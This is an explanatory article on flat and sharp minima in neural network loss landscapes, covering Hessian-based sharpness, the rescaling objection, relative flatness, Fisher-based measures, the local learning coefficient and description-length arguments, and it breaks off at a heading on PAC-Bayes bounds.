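# Flat and sharp minima in neural networks, and whether training stops before representations converge

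## What minima, flatness and learned representations are

A flat minimum is a setting of a neural network's weights around which the training loss barely changes, and a sharp minimum is one around which the loss rises steeply. Researchers disagree about whether flat minima make networks perform better on new data, and about whether ordinary training runs stop before a network's internal encoding of its inputs has reached a form that works beyond the training data.

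### Weights, loss and training

A neural network is a function built from layers of simple units, or neurons. Its weights are the adjustable numbers that set how strongly each unit feeds into the next layer. The training loss is a single number that measures how badly the network does on its training data. For a network that predicts quantities, it might be the average squared error. For a language model, it is usually the average negative log-probability the model assigned to the actual next token (a word or piece of a word). With the data held fixed, the loss is a function of the weights alone, called the loss landscape. With two weights, one could draw it as a surface whose height is the loss.

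Gradient descent is the standard way to lower the loss. The gradient is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and each step moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction: new w = w − η × gradient, where η is the step size or learning rate. Computing the gradient over all the data at every step would take too much computation, so stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates it from a random sample, called a minibatch. The estimate differs from the true gradient by a random amount, called minibatch noise, which makes the path jitter. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?*, find that late in training the noise depends on the ratio of learning rate to batch size. They got nearly identical loss curves whether they cut the learning rate by a factor of 16, enlarged the batch by a factor of 16, or did both by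 a factor of 4.

Many training runs add weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. Generalisation is performance on data outside the training set, and the generalisation gap is the difference between test and training loss or error. A network that has memorised its training examples can have zero training loss and a very large gap.

Strictly, a minimum is a setting of the weights from which no small change lowers the training loss. Training often ends somewhere else. *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) reports that deep networks are widely believed to stop at points that are not true minima. *On the generalization of learning algorithms that do not converge* (Chandramoorthy, Loukas and colleagues, 2022) starts from evidence that weights often oscillate indefinitely under SGD. Most of the literature uses "minimum" loosely to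 mean the low-loss point where a run ended.

### Why minima form connected sets

Minima in large networks form continuous sets rather than separate pits, and a network with two weights shows why. Let the output be w2·w1·x, and suppose the network is trained on a single example, input 1 with answer 1. The loss ½(w1·w2 − 1)² is zero wherever w1·w2 = 1, including at (1, 1), (2, 0.5), (10, 0.1) and every other point on the curve through them. The minima form a curve because a single example gives only one equation, which is not enough to determine two weights.

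Cooper (2018) proved the general version in *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks*. The result covers a smooth network with n weights, one output and d training examples, where n is larger than d. Each example imposes one equation on the weights, and each equation normally removes one dimension. After an arbitrarily small change to the data, if one is needed, the zero-loss set is either empty or a smooth surface of dimension n − d. If the network has several outputs, each example imposes one equation per output. Fitting a million weights to 60,000 images with ten outputs each would leave a surface of 400,000 dimensions.

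The theorem does not guarantee that this surface is connected. In the two-weight network, the curve has one branch where both weights are positive and another where both are negative, with no zero-loss path between them. Adding a second hidden neuron joins the branches, because the new neuron can produce the whole output while the old one's weights change sign. *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2021) similarly proves that, for networks just large enough to fit their data, adding one neuron per layer connects their separate minima into a single zero-loss set. Researchers have also studied this question empirically, and *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2026) cites methods that construct curves joining several well-performing solutions.

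All the points on such a set fit the training data equally well, but they may behave differently on other data, as Jacobsen, Jakobsen and colleagues (2026) stress in *Don't Stop Me Yet*. People therefore can't use the training loss alone to distinguish good solutions from bad ones, so they look for another property, such as flatness, that might work.

Counting equations works less well for language models. Zhou and colleagues train theirs on 50 to 1,000 tokens per weight, so the data constraints far outnumber the weights and Cooper's theorem does not apply. Minima can still be connected for another reason. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) use a symmetry of networks with rectifier units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Multiplying one layer's weights by any positive number and dividing the next layer's by the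 same number leaves the network's function unchanged. Where this symmetry holds, every minimum belongs to a continuum of equivalent ones, however much data there is. Weight decay distinguishes between these minima because it favours small weights. For example, if w1 and w2 are positive and w1·w2 = 1, the sum of their squares is lowest when both equal 1.

### Flat is not the same as broad

The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights, and it describes how the landscape curves near a point. The simplest case is a bowl with its minimum at zero:

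L = ½(a·w1² + b·w2²)

Here the Hessian has a and b on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Suppose a = 100 and b = 1. Moving w1 by 0.1 from the minimum raises the loss by ½ × 100 × 0.01 = 0.5, while moving w2 by the same amount raises it by 0.005. The loss has a hundred times more curvature along w1 than along w2, so the sharpness of this minimum depends on the direction.

In a real network the steep directions rarely line up with single weights, so the eigenvalues of the Hessian, which are the curvatures along its principal directions, take the place of a and b. A sharp minimum has many large eigenvalues, while a flat minimum has mostly small ones. Some can be exactly zero. The two-weight network at (1, 1) has eigenvalues 2 and 0, and the zero eigenvalue is the curvature in the direction of the curve of equivalent solutions. Cooper shows that the Hessian at a typical zero-loss point has d positive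 eigenvalues and n − d that are zero.

Curvature also limits the learning rate. On the bowl, each step of gradient descent multiplies w1 by (1 − 100η). With η = 0.01, w1 reaches zero in one step. With η = 0.03, the factor is −2, so w1 flips sign and doubles in size at every step. The limit is 2/a, here 0.02, and more generally 2 divided by the largest eigenvalue. A run with a large learning rate therefore cannot settle at a minimum that is too sharp. Real networks can keep training past the limit, however. *Understanding the unstable convergence of gradient descent* (2022) describes runs in which the loss bounces up and down but still falls over the long term.

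A minimum's breadth is a different quantity from its sharpness. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, measure the volume of a basin, the region around a minimum where the training loss stays below some threshold. For the bowl and a threshold ε, that region is an ellipse of area 2πε/√(a·b). Compare a minimum with curvatures 100 and 0.01 to one with curvatures 10 and 10. The first is ten times as sharp in its steepest direction, yet its low-loss region is ten times as large. Differences in volume grow quickly with the number of weights. If one basin is twice as wide as another along each of N weights, it has 2^N times the volume. For a million weights, that factor has about 301,000 digits.

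Curvature can also mislead about breadth because it describes only the immediate surroundings of a minimum. A narrow notch in the middle of a wide plain has high curvature at the bottom, yet the region below a threshold slightly above the notch includes the whole plain. *Roughness Index for Loss Landscapes of Neural Network Models* (2021) raises this objection to volumes computed from the Hessian, a calculation that assumes the bowl shape continues outwards. *On the geometry of flat minima* (2025) says there is no commonly agreed definition of flatness, so any claim that flatness matters has to include the measure used.

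### Representations, and three meanings of "converged"

When an input passes through a network, each unit produces a number, its activation. The pattern of activations is the network's representation of that input. Researchers study it by looking at which inputs activate which units, or by fitting a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to predict some property of the input from the activations.

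When people say that representations "converge", they can mean at least three things. The first is settling, where the representation stops changing within a single run. The second is agreement, where separate runs, perhaps of different networks, arrive at similar representations. The third is generality, where the representation supports correct answers on inputs outside the training data.

Even in the two-weight network, a representation can stop changing and agree across runs while the network still gets the rule wrong. Suppose the true rule is to square the input, and training again uses only the input 1. Every successful run reaches w1·w2 = 1 and stops, so the representation has settled. The hidden unit's activation is proportional to the input in every run, so the runs also agree, up to scale. But for the input 3, the network outputs 3 instead of 9. More training steps would change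 nothing, because x and x² are equal at the only training input and the training loss is already zero.

The opposite combination occurred in a much larger network. In *Representational drift in a code model*, Wilam (2026) followed a language model with 1.5 billion weights through two trillion tokens of training. For each of 169 pieces of Python grammar, such as the keyword that opens a loop, Wilam recorded the 5% of neurons that responded most to it. None of the 169 sets had stopped changing by the last checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights). A linear probe could still identify the grammar with a median accuracy above 99% at each of the three trained checkpoints where Wilam ran it. This is one run of one model, but it shows that a representation can be useful without having settled, at least if settling means that the same neurons keep responding most to the same grammar.

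Grokking is the best-known gap between fitting and generality. A network fits its training data perfectly while its accuracy on held-out data stays poor, often no better than chance. After many more training steps with no visible progress, held-out accuracy climbs abruptly. Researchers at OpenAI introduced the term in 2022 for small networks that learn arithmetic-like tasks. Grokking does not always happen. In the three-digit addition runs of *Convergent Evolution* (2026), test accuracy jumped after 1.5 to 2 billion tokens with one random seed but stayed at chance with another seed and the same optimiser, though the second run never fully fitted its training data. In the paper's language models, number representations formed smoothly from the start of training.

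### What ends a training run

A training budget is the number of steps, tokens or arithmetic operations allotted to a run, and developers usually set it in advance. Each unit can be converted into the others. For example, one of Zhou and colleagues' runs took 20,480 steps at 7.8 million tokens per step, or about 160 billion tokens, which is roughly 940 tokens for each of the model's 170 million weights.

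Money and hardware limit how much computation a developer can use for training. Because computation grows roughly with the number of weights times the number of tokens, a developer can use the same amount to train a large model briefly or a small one for longer. The compute-optimal budget is the split that gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of computation. The calculation does not include the state of the network's representations. A run with this budget generally ends while the loss is still falling, because more steps would help less than a larger model would have. Developers also train well past that point, as Zhou and colleagues did.

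The loss curve can look level before training reaches that state. If training on the bowl starts at (1, 1) with a learning rate of 0.01, the loss drops from 50.5 to 0.49 in a single step. On a plot scaled to the first value, the curve looks level from then on, even though w2 has covered only 1% of its way to the minimum after that step.

Connected minima add a more basic problem, because the weights can move any distance along a zero-loss set without affecting the loss curve. Lipton (2016), in *Stuck in a What?*, tracked paths through weight space and found large movements through flat regions while the loss appeared to have converged. Such movement need not matter. For example, the network computes the same function everywhere along the curve w1·w2 = 1.

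The loss is also an average, so it can hide changes that matter. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, tested a small language model on choosing which of two people a sentence should name next. Between steps 1,000 and 10,000, its loss on ordinary text fell at every checkpoint, from 3.73 to 2.68, while its accuracy on the task dropped below chance and then recovered. Similarly, *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training* (2025) finds that the vectors a model assigns to words match many linguistic features best about 15% of the way through training and keep shifting substantially afterward.

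### The two disputes

The first dispute is over whether flatness causes better generalisation. Dinh and colleagues trace the idea that flat minima generalise better to Hochreiter and Schmidhuber in 1997. The argument is that if the loss tolerates errors in the weights, the weights can be specified less precisely, and a solution with a shorter description should be less prone to overfitting. Critics reply that generalisation depends on the function a network computes, and that flatness is at most a by-product of learning a good function. Both sides can accept that flatness and generalisation often go together, but they disagree about how generalisation would change if a network were made flatter and nothing else changed.

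The second dispute is over whether a fixed training budget ends before a network's representations have settled into general forms. Those who think it does point to grokking and to slow changes after the loss has levelled off. Others hold that the useful structure forms early and that later changes are mostly refinement or drift. One conjecture links the two disputes by proposing that training keeps moving towards flatter solutions after the loss levels off, and that these solutions carry more general representations. Both parts must be true for the conjecture to hold, and each needs its own evidence.

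## How flatness is measured and why the measures disagree

Researchers use at least seven measures of flatness, and these can disagree about which of two minima is flatter. The older measures depend only on how the loss rises around a point in weight space. Dinh and colleagues showed in 2017 that these measures can grow without limit while the network's function stays the same. Researchers designed most of the newer measures to fix this problem.

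### Curvature and loss rise

The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian is the curvature in the direction where the loss curves most, and it limits the learning rate. Papers that use "sharpness" without defining it often mean this eigenvalue. Nobody writes out the full Hessian of a large network, because n weights have n² second derivatives, or a trillion for a million weights. *FAM* (2023), a paper on training networks for flatness, reports that researchers were already stressing this computational burden in 2016.

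Software can multiply the Hessian by any vector without computing the full matrix, which takes about as much compute as a few gradient computations. When a random vector is multiplied by the Hessian repeatedly, it turns towards the direction of strongest curvature, and the factor by which it grows at each step approaches the largest eigenvalue.

The trace of the Hessian H is the sum of its eigenvalues, so it reflects curvature in every direction. It also equals the sum of the diagonal entries. Averaging v·Hv over many vectors v whose entries are randomly +1 or −1 gives an estimate of the trace. In the two-weight network with loss ½(w1·w2 − 1)², all four entries of the Hessian at (1, 1) are 1, so the trace is 2. The vector (1, 1) gives 4 and the vector (1, −1) gives 0, which average to 2.

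Other measures skip derivatives and compare losses directly. The worst-case rise within a radius r is

max over |v| ≤ r of [L(w + v) − L(w)] / (1 + L(w))

One measure of sharpness is the largest rise in loss within a distance r of the weights w, divided by 1 + L(w), where L(w) is the loss at w. Dinh and colleagues adapt it from earlier work by Keskar and colleagues, and show that for small r it is about r²/2 times the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, divided by 1 + L(w). At larger radii it also reflects steep increases in loss that local curvature does not show. Finding the maximum requires a separate optimisation run, which gives too low a value if it stops early. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a training method that lowers the worst loss within a small distance of the current weights, approximates the worst point with a single gradient step.

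The average rise is simpler to compute and needs no second derivatives. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, perturb the weights 100 times by a fixed small distance and average the absolute change in loss. If the directions are random, the expected rise near a minimum is about r² × trace / (2n), where r is the distance, n is the number of weights, and the trace is that of the loss's Hessian.

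The worst-case rise in loss depends on the Hessian's largest eigenvalue, while the average rise depends on its trace, so the two measures can disagree. Suppose a network with a million weights has two minima. At minimum A, one eigenvalue is 100 and the rest are zero, while at minimum B every eigenvalue is 1. For perturbations of length 0.1, the worst-case rise is 0.5 for A and 0.005 for B, which makes A a hundred times sharper. The average rise is 0.0000005 for A and 0.005 for B, which makes A ten thousand times flatter. Both results are correct, because the worst-case perturbation points along A's one curved direction, and a random perturbation almost never lines up with it.

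### The rescaling objection

On the two-weight network's curve of minima, where w1·w2 = 1, the Hessian's only nonzero eigenvalue is w1² + w2². Adding a rectifier between the two weights makes the output w2·max(0, w1·x). Where both weights are positive, the loss on the single training input, 1, is unchanged. For the input 3, the network at (1, 1) outputs 3. At (10, 0.1), the hidden unit produces 30 and the second weight reduces it to 3. Negative inputs give zero in both cases. The two weight settings compute the same function on every input, so they generalise equally well, yet all of the measures above differ between them.

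| Measure | At (1, 1) | At (10, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Largest Hessian eigenvalue | 2 | 100.01 |
| Hessian trace | 2 | 100.01 |
| Worst-case rise, radius 0.1 | 0.011 | 0.50 |
| Average rise, radius 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.25 |

At (1000, 0.001), the eigenvalue would be about a million. Dinh and colleagues prove a general version for rectifier networks. Multiplying one layer's weights by α and dividing the next layer's by α reduces the second derivatives within the first of these layers by a factor of α² and increases those within the next by the same factor. Any minimum with a nonzero Hessian therefore has equivalent minima with arbitrarily large top eigenvalues.

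Requiring many large eigenvalues before calling a minimum sharp doesn't avoid the problem, because Dinh and colleagues show that rescaling a deeper network can inflate most of them together. If r eigenvalues are nonzero, at least r minus the number of weights in the smallest layer can grow without limit. The worst-case rise fails for another reason, which the table shows. At (10, 0.1), a step of 0.1 brings w2 to zero, so the network outputs zero and the loss is 0.5. In any rectifier network, a layer can be shrunk until the point where all its weights are zero lies within the chosen radius. Dinh and colleagues could not find a similar construction for a variant that searches for the maximum only within a random subspace.

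The volume of the low-loss region is infinite for every minimum, so it can distinguish minima only when restricted to a bounded neighbourhood. In the two-weight network, the loss stays below 0.0001 wherever w1·w2 is within about 0.014 of 1. This strip gets thinner as w1 grows, but it never ends, and every doubling of w1 adds about 0.02 to its area, so the total area is infinite.

Rescaling can flatten this minimum only to a certain point, however, because the sum w1² + w2² is never below 2 on the curve w1·w2 = 1. *Deep linear networks for regression are implicitly regularized towards flat minima* (2024) shows that in networks without rectifiers, too, shrinking one weight matrix can make a minimum arbitrarily sharp, but sharpness has a lower limit, which grows in proportion to depth. With ten weights multiplied together instead of two, the flattest minimum has a largest eigenvalue of 10. The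 same largest eigenvalue can therefore indicate a very flat minimum in a deep network and a fairly sharp one in a shallow network.

Curvature also depends on the coordinates used to describe the weights. Suppose a network has one weight and loss ½(w − 1)², so its curvature at the minimum is 1. If a program stores the weight as u, with w = u³, the curvature at the same solution is 9. Practitioners do change coordinates. Weight normalisation, a common technique, stores a weight vector as a length and a separate direction vector. Rescaling the direction vector doesn't change the network's output, but Dinh and colleagues show that it can make the curvature with respect to that vector arbitrarily large or small.

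The objection does not settle whether the minima that training finds differ in a meaningful way. Dinh and colleagues accept that minima which generalise well tend to be flatter. Training need not reach (1000, 0.001), and weight decay pulls the two-weight network towards (1, 1). The largest eigenvalue may therefore be informative among networks whose weights have similar scales, but it is much less reliable if the training methods being compared also change those scales. Petzka, Kamp and colleagues (2020), in *Relative Flatness and Generalization*, rescaled trained networks without altering their functions and found that measures sensitive to rescaling correlated much less with the generalisation gap.

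### Relative flatness

Petzka and colleagues repair the problem by multiplying curvature by the size of the weights. Their measure applies to one layer at a time. If w_s is the row of weights leading into unit s of that layer, and H_s,t contains the second derivatives of the training loss with respect to rows s and t, then relative flatness is

κ = sum over all s and t of (w_s · w_t) × trace(H_s,t)

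Despite the name, a larger κ means a sharper minimum. For the second layer of the two-weight network, the curvature in w2 is w1², so κ is w2² × w1². This is 1 × 1 at (1, 1) and 0.01 × 100 at (10, 0.1). κ is 1 everywhere on the curve because w1w2 is 1 there.

The multiplication by weight size follows from an identity. A 10% increase in every feature, meaning every activation that enters the layer, has the same effect on the layer's output as a 10% increase in every weight. More generally, applying a matrix A to the features is equivalent to applying it to the weights: w(φ + Aφ) = (w + wA)φ. We can therefore use relative changes in the weights to measure how the loss responds to small relative changes in the features, and use that response to guess the loss on inputs outside the training data.

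Petzka and colleagues proved a version of this guess under two conditions. The training examples must represent the data well in feature space, and labels must be locally constant, meaning that a small change in the features does not change the correct label. If both conditions hold, the generalisation gap is roughly at most δ²κ/(2m), where m is the number of features and δ is the relative size of the perturbation. To test the label condition, they generated 100 artificial two-class datasets of 500 points at each level of class separation. The correlation between κ and the gap weakened as the classes moved closer together, and disappeared once labels were no longer locally constant.

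Rescaling whole layers does not change relative flatness, but rescaling individual neurons can. Suppose two hidden neurons each produce 1 and the output adds them with weights (1, 1). For squared error on this one example, κ for the output layer is (1 + 1) × (1 + 1) = 4. Multiplying both activations by 10 and dividing both weights by 10 leaves κ at 4. If only the first neuron is rescaled this way, the activations are (10, 1), the weights are (0.1, 1), and κ rises to 1.01 × 101, or about 102, even though the network still computes the same function. Petzka and colleagues can remove this dependence by first rescaling each feature according to its variation over the sample.

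Each layer has its own κ, so the choice of layer also remains open. Calculating κ takes a moderate to large amount of computation. Mason-Williams and colleagues calculate it only for the last layer and still describe it as computationally demanding, because it requires the trace of every Hessian block. The number of blocks is the square of the number of output classes, so a layer with ten classes has 100 blocks.

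In linear regression, the Hessian is the same at every weight setting, so any measure that uses only the Hessian gives every solution the same value. In this case, κ reduces to a constant times the squared length of the weight vector, which is the penalty used in ridge regression, a standard method for preventing overfitting. κ therefore partly measures weight size, which people associated with generalisation before they considered flatness.

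### Fisher-based measures

The Fisher information matrix describes how strongly a model's predicted probabilities respond to changes in its weights. For each example, one takes the gradient of the log-probability the model gives to a label, multiplies every entry by every other entry, and averages the results. Liang, Poggio and colleagues (2017), in *Fisher-Rao Metric, Geometry, and Complexity of Neural Networks*, use it to define the Fisher-Rao norm:

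‖w‖² = average over examples of (w · gradient of the loss on that example)²

The expression in brackets is the rate at which an example's loss changes when all the weights grow by the same percentage. In a rectifier network with k layers of weights and no constant offsets, growing every weight by a factor of 1 + t multiplies the output by (1 + t)^k. This gives a formula that needs no derivatives with respect to the weights:

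‖w‖² = k² × average of (output × derivative of the loss with respect to the output)²

Computing the norm takes only one pass over the data. Two weight settings of the same architecture that compute the same function have the same norm, so neuron-by-neuron rescaling does not change it either.

The norm depends on which labels enter the average, a choice Liang and colleagues deliberately leave open. With the actual training label, the loss derivative is zero everywhere on the curve w1·w2 = 1, so the norm is zero. If the labels are instead the network's own predictions plus random noise of variance 1, the squared norm is 4 at every point on the curve. With these noisy labels, the squared norm also equals the expected value of w·Hw, which relates the norm to flatness.

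The norm still depends on depth. Three weights whose product is 1 compute the same function as two weights whose product is 1, but their squared norm is 9 instead of 4. Mason-Williams and colleagues set the layer count k to 21 for ResNet-18, 18 for VGG19 and 26 for a vision transformer, all standard image networks, so part of any difference in the norm between these architectures comes from k. The norm also depends on the choice of coordinates. If a single weight w = 1 is stored as u, where w = u³, the squared norm rises from 1 to 9, just as the curvature did. Liang and colleagues claim only an infinitesimal form of invariance under such nonlinear changes.

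*Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD Toward Flat Minima* (Ahmed, Sarmah and Dutta, 2026) measures sharpness by trace(G⁻¹H), where G is the Fisher matrix and H is the Hessian. At a minimum, a smooth, invertible change of coordinates transforms both matrices in the same way, so the trace stays the same. In the cube example, G and H both go from 1 to 9, so their ratio stays at 1.

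The cancellation requires G to have an inverse, and Ahmed and colleagues assume that it does near every minimum. G has no inverse in the two-weight network, because moving along the curve leaves the predictions unchanged, so G is zero in that direction. The same is true of any network with a continuous rescaling symmetry. The ratio may also cancel too much. When a network fits its data exactly under squared error, H and G are proportional, so in the directions where the ratio exists it is the same constant at every minimum. The measure would then depend only on the number of those directions, not on how steep the loss is along them.

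In their experiments, Ahmed and colleagues keep only the diagonal of each matrix and add a small constant to each entry of G to avoid dividing by zero. They acknowledge that this estimate is only approximately invariant. In the two-weight network, with noise of variance 1 and an added constant of 0.01, the estimate would be 1.98 at (1, 1) and 1.50 at (10, 0.1). It varies far less than the Hessian trace, which goes from 2 to 100.01, but the ranking now depends on a constant chosen for numerical convenience. Ahmed and colleagues report that the estimate tracked test performance better than the Hessian trace did on small networks trained on two standard image datasets.

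*Dissipative Learning* (2026) proposes minimising Fisher-Rao distance during training instead of computing it afterwards. It describes the Fisher-Rao norm as an upper bound on several older measures of weight size. But Liang and colleagues proved that their Fisher-Rao norm, divided by the number of layers, is a lower bound on those measures. A small Fisher-Rao norm therefore does not guarantee that the older measures are small.

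A measure that is invariant to rescaling may still predict generalisation poorly. Petzka and colleagues trained LeNet5, a small image network, to 110 different minima on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, by varying the starting weights, learning rate, batch size and optimiser. Of the five measures they compared, relative flatness correlated most strongly with the generalisation gap. The Fisher-Rao norm, which is also invariant, correlated most weakly, behind the Hessian trace and the length of the weight vector, which are not invariant. These results cover one architecture on one dataset and come from the paper that introduced relative flatness.

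### Why curvature can miss volume

The Hessian contains only second derivatives, so in a direction where these are zero, it cannot show whether the loss rises slowly or stays level. Such directions are called degenerate. The table below compares four losses on the square from −1 to 1. Each has a minimum at the origin, and the middle columns show the area where the loss is below a tolerance ε.

| Loss | Hessian eigenvalues at the origin | Area, ε = 0.0001 | Area, ε = 0.000001 | Local learning coefficient |
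|---|---|---|---|---|
| w1² + w2² | 2 and 2 | 0.0003 | 0.000003 | 1 |
| w1⁴ + w2⁴ | 0 and 0 | 0.037 | 0.0037 | 1/2 |
| w1²·w2² | 0 and 0 | 0.22 | 0.032 | 1/2 |
| w1²·w2⁴ | 0 and 0 | 0.76 | 0.25 | 1/4 |

At the larger tolerance, the points whose loss stays within the tolerance form a small disc for w1² + w2². For w1²·w2², they form a cross along both axes with about 700 times the area. The last three losses have identical Hessians at the origin, but their areas differ by a factor of up to 20. The usual formula for the volume of a bowl fails here because it divides by the square root of the product of the curvatures, which is zero.

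The areas also shrink at different rates. When the tolerance falls by a factor of 100, the disc loses 99% of its area and the region for w1²·w2⁴ loses only about two thirds. Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed for statistical models with degenerate directions, uses this rate as its measure of complexity. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, apply it to single minima of neural networks. Near a minimum, the volume V(ε) of weights whose loss is within ε of the lowest value follows

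V(ε) ≈ c × ε^λ × (−log ε)^(m − 1)

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. The whole number m, called the multiplicity, is usually less important. For w1²·w2², m is 2, which is why that area fell by a factor of 7 rather than 10. At an ordinary bowl-shaped minimum with n weights, λ is n/2, and the curvature affects only the constant c. Degenerate directions lower λ. As the tolerance shrinks, a difference in λ eventually outweighs any difference in c, so degeneracy matters more than curvature at small enough tolerances.

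The coefficient can also be interpreted in terms of description length. Halving a small tolerance adds λ bits to the description of the weights, so a solution with a low λ needs less precision. This extends the old argument for flat minima to include degenerate directions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of AI models, still interprets a low coefficient this way, as a sign of lower effective complexity.

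Lau and colleagues prove that λ is unchanged by any smooth, invertible change of variables. This result covers rescaling whole layers, rescaling single neurons, and the cube example. In the two-weight network, λ is 1/2 at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1), although the low-loss region inside a small circle of fixed size is about seven times larger at (1, 1). Rescaling changes c but not the exponent λ.

### What degeneracy does for a learner

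The theory's results about learning concern Bayesian learners, which keep a probability distribution over all weight settings instead of picking one. After n training examples, the most probability goes to the region around the minimum with the lowest value of n × loss + λ × log n. Suppose solution A has a loss 0.01 higher than solution B but a λ that is lower by 10. With 1,000 examples, the higher loss raises A's sum by 10 relative to B's and the lower λ reduces it by 69, so A is favored. With 100,000 examples, the increase is 1,000 and the reduction only 115, so B is favored. A Bayesian learner can therefore move from a simple, less accurate solution to a complex, more accurate one as data accumulates.

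Ordinary training is not Bayesian, so applying Bayesian results to it is an analogy. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues say this explicitly in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024), where they use the coefficient to divide training into stages. They also explain why Hessian statistics are a poor substitute. The trace and the largest eigenvalue ignore degenerate directions. The Hessian's rank reflects how many there are, but does not distinguish a direction in which the loss rises as a fourth power from one in which it never rises.

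*Why I stopped being into basin broadness*, a post on an online forum, makes a similar complaint about earlier work on broad basins. It describes a period when many people expected the Hessian at the end of training to indicate how well a network would generalise. The post splits the Hessian into two terms. The first comes from the Jacobian, the matrix of how each output responds to each weight. The second multiplies second derivatives of the outputs by the loss gradient with respect to the outputs, so it vanishes when the network fits its data exactly under squared error. The post concludes that most of the useful information is in the Jacobian, and that one may as well study the Jacobian directly, or the neural tangent kernel, which is the Jacobian multiplied by its own transpose.

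That replacement does not avoid the rescaling objection. In the two-weight network, the tangent kernel for the single training example is w1² + w2², which equals the Hessian eigenvalue, so rescaling also raises it from 2 to 100.01.

The argument about degeneracy comes from a comment below the post. The commenter calls analyses that ignore degenerate directions "inherently flawed" and gives the example of a single weight with loss w^(2k). The second derivative at zero is 0 for every k ≥ 2, but λ is 1/(2k), so the basin gets broader as k increases. On this view, the intuition that broad basins are good was roughly right, but second derivatives were the wrong way to measure breadth. The commenter accepts that real training is not Bayesian but says the Bayesian quantities are still relevant to it.

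### Estimating the coefficient

No one can compute λ exactly for a realistic network, so Lau and colleagues estimate it by sampling. Starting from the trained weights, their procedure takes small gradient steps, adds random noise at each step, and pulls the weights back towards the starting point. The estimate is

(n / log n) × (average loss of the samples − loss at the starting point)

This measure resembles the average loss rise, except that the gradient steps keep the samples in low-loss regions, so they spread out along degenerate directions. Each sample takes about as much computation as one ordinary training step. Lau and colleagues checked the method on networks without rectifiers that had up to 100 million weights, where the correct answer is known from theory. When they trained an 18-layer image network on CIFAR-10, higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum gave lower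 estimates and higher test accuracy, even though most of the training losses had fallen to nearly zero.

*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) argues that this sampling takes too many passes over the data to stabilise, and instead estimates the volume itself from a small number of samples. Its method can also define the region by how much the network's predictions change, which allows measurements far from any minimum. The drawback is that the volume, unlike the exponent, depends on scale and coordinates.

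In practice, the estimated coefficient also lacks some of that independence. The pull towards the starting point uses ordinary distance between weights, which rescaling changes, and the researcher chooses its strength. The estimate also depends on the loss tolerance. For the loss ½(w1² + 0.00000001·w2²), the exact coefficient is 1, because both directions have some curvature. But at a tolerance of 0.0001, w2 can move by 141 in either direction, so a sampler that stays within a distance of 1 would detect almost no effect from w2 and return about 1/2. That estimate may well be more useful for a network with finite data, but it describes the landscape at one chosen scale, as the loss rise within a radius does.

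## The case that flat minima generalise better

Proponents claim that flatness itself helps a network perform well on new data. If the loss barely changes when the weights move, the training examples constrain the weights only loosely, so the solution can store fewer quirks of those examples. Many also claim that ordinary training favours flat solutions, which would help explain why networks with more weights than examples generalise at all.

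### Flat minima have shorter descriptions

In *Flat Minima*, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997) define a flat minimum as a large connected region of weight space where every setting of the weights gives low error and nearly the same outputs. They approximate the region with a box centred on the trained weights. A weight's tolerance is half the width of the box along that weight's axis.

A weight with a large tolerance takes few bits to describe. One can encode it by repeatedly halving the range of allowed values, each time keeping the half that contains the weight and writing down one bit, until the remaining interval fits inside the tolerance. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's weights lie between −30 and 30. If one of them is 10 and can move by 4 in either direction, the halvings give 0 to 30, 0 to 15, 7.5 to 15, and 7.5 to 11.25. Only the last of these fits between 6 and 14, so the weight takes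 4 bits. With a tolerance of 0.01, it takes 12. A weight that can take any value in the range needs no bits, and one can delete it.

A hundred weights need 400 bits at 4 bits each and 1,200 bits at 12 bits each. Halving the tolerance on one weight adds about one bit, so the weights whose tolerances define the box with the largest volume have the shortest description.

A counting argument connects short descriptions to generalisation. Suppose the labels of 1,000 training examples were coin flips. Any one network would match them all with probability 2^−1000. At most 2^400 networks have 400-bit descriptions, so the chance that even one of them matches is at most 2^−600. If a 400-bit network fits 1,000 real labels, luck is a very poor explanation. With 1,200 bits there are up to 2^1200 candidates, enough for some to match noise, so a perfect fit proves little. The argument only works if one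 chooses the code that assigns descriptions to networks before seeing the labels. Otherwise, one could design a code that gives any chosen network a short description.

Any code for describing a network's weights includes an assumption about which networks are likely. In 1993, Hinton and van Camp's *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights* described a scheme in which a weight value with probability p takes −log p bits to encode. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber objected that there may be no single choice of probabilities that suits every architecture and dataset, so they made assumptions about functions instead of weights. They accepted that if all target functions were equally likely, no method could be expected to beat one that only reduces training error. Their argument therefore depends on real problems tending to have simple solutions.

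They tested the idea with an algorithm that minimises the training error and the bit count together. On a classification task with 200 noisy training points, the lowest achievable error rate was 9.27%. Ten ordinarily trained networks ended 1.10 to 1.37 percentage points above that rate. Ten networks trained for flatness from the same starting weights ended at most 0.25 points above it. The flat networks used a single hidden unit with a weight of 30 or −30, the largest size allowed, so the method does not simply shrink weights.

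Their stock market results were less consistent. They scored each method by the index movements it predicted correctly minus those it got wrong, as a percentage of all movement. On weekly data, flat minimum search averaged 21.26, against 12.97 for weight decay and 8.08 for ordinary training. On quarterly data, flat minimum search and weight decay nearly tied, averaging 43.62 and 43.49. These networks had at most 20 hidden units and the stock market test sets had at most 100 examples, so the results are weak evidence about large modern networks.

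### The PAC-Bayes bound

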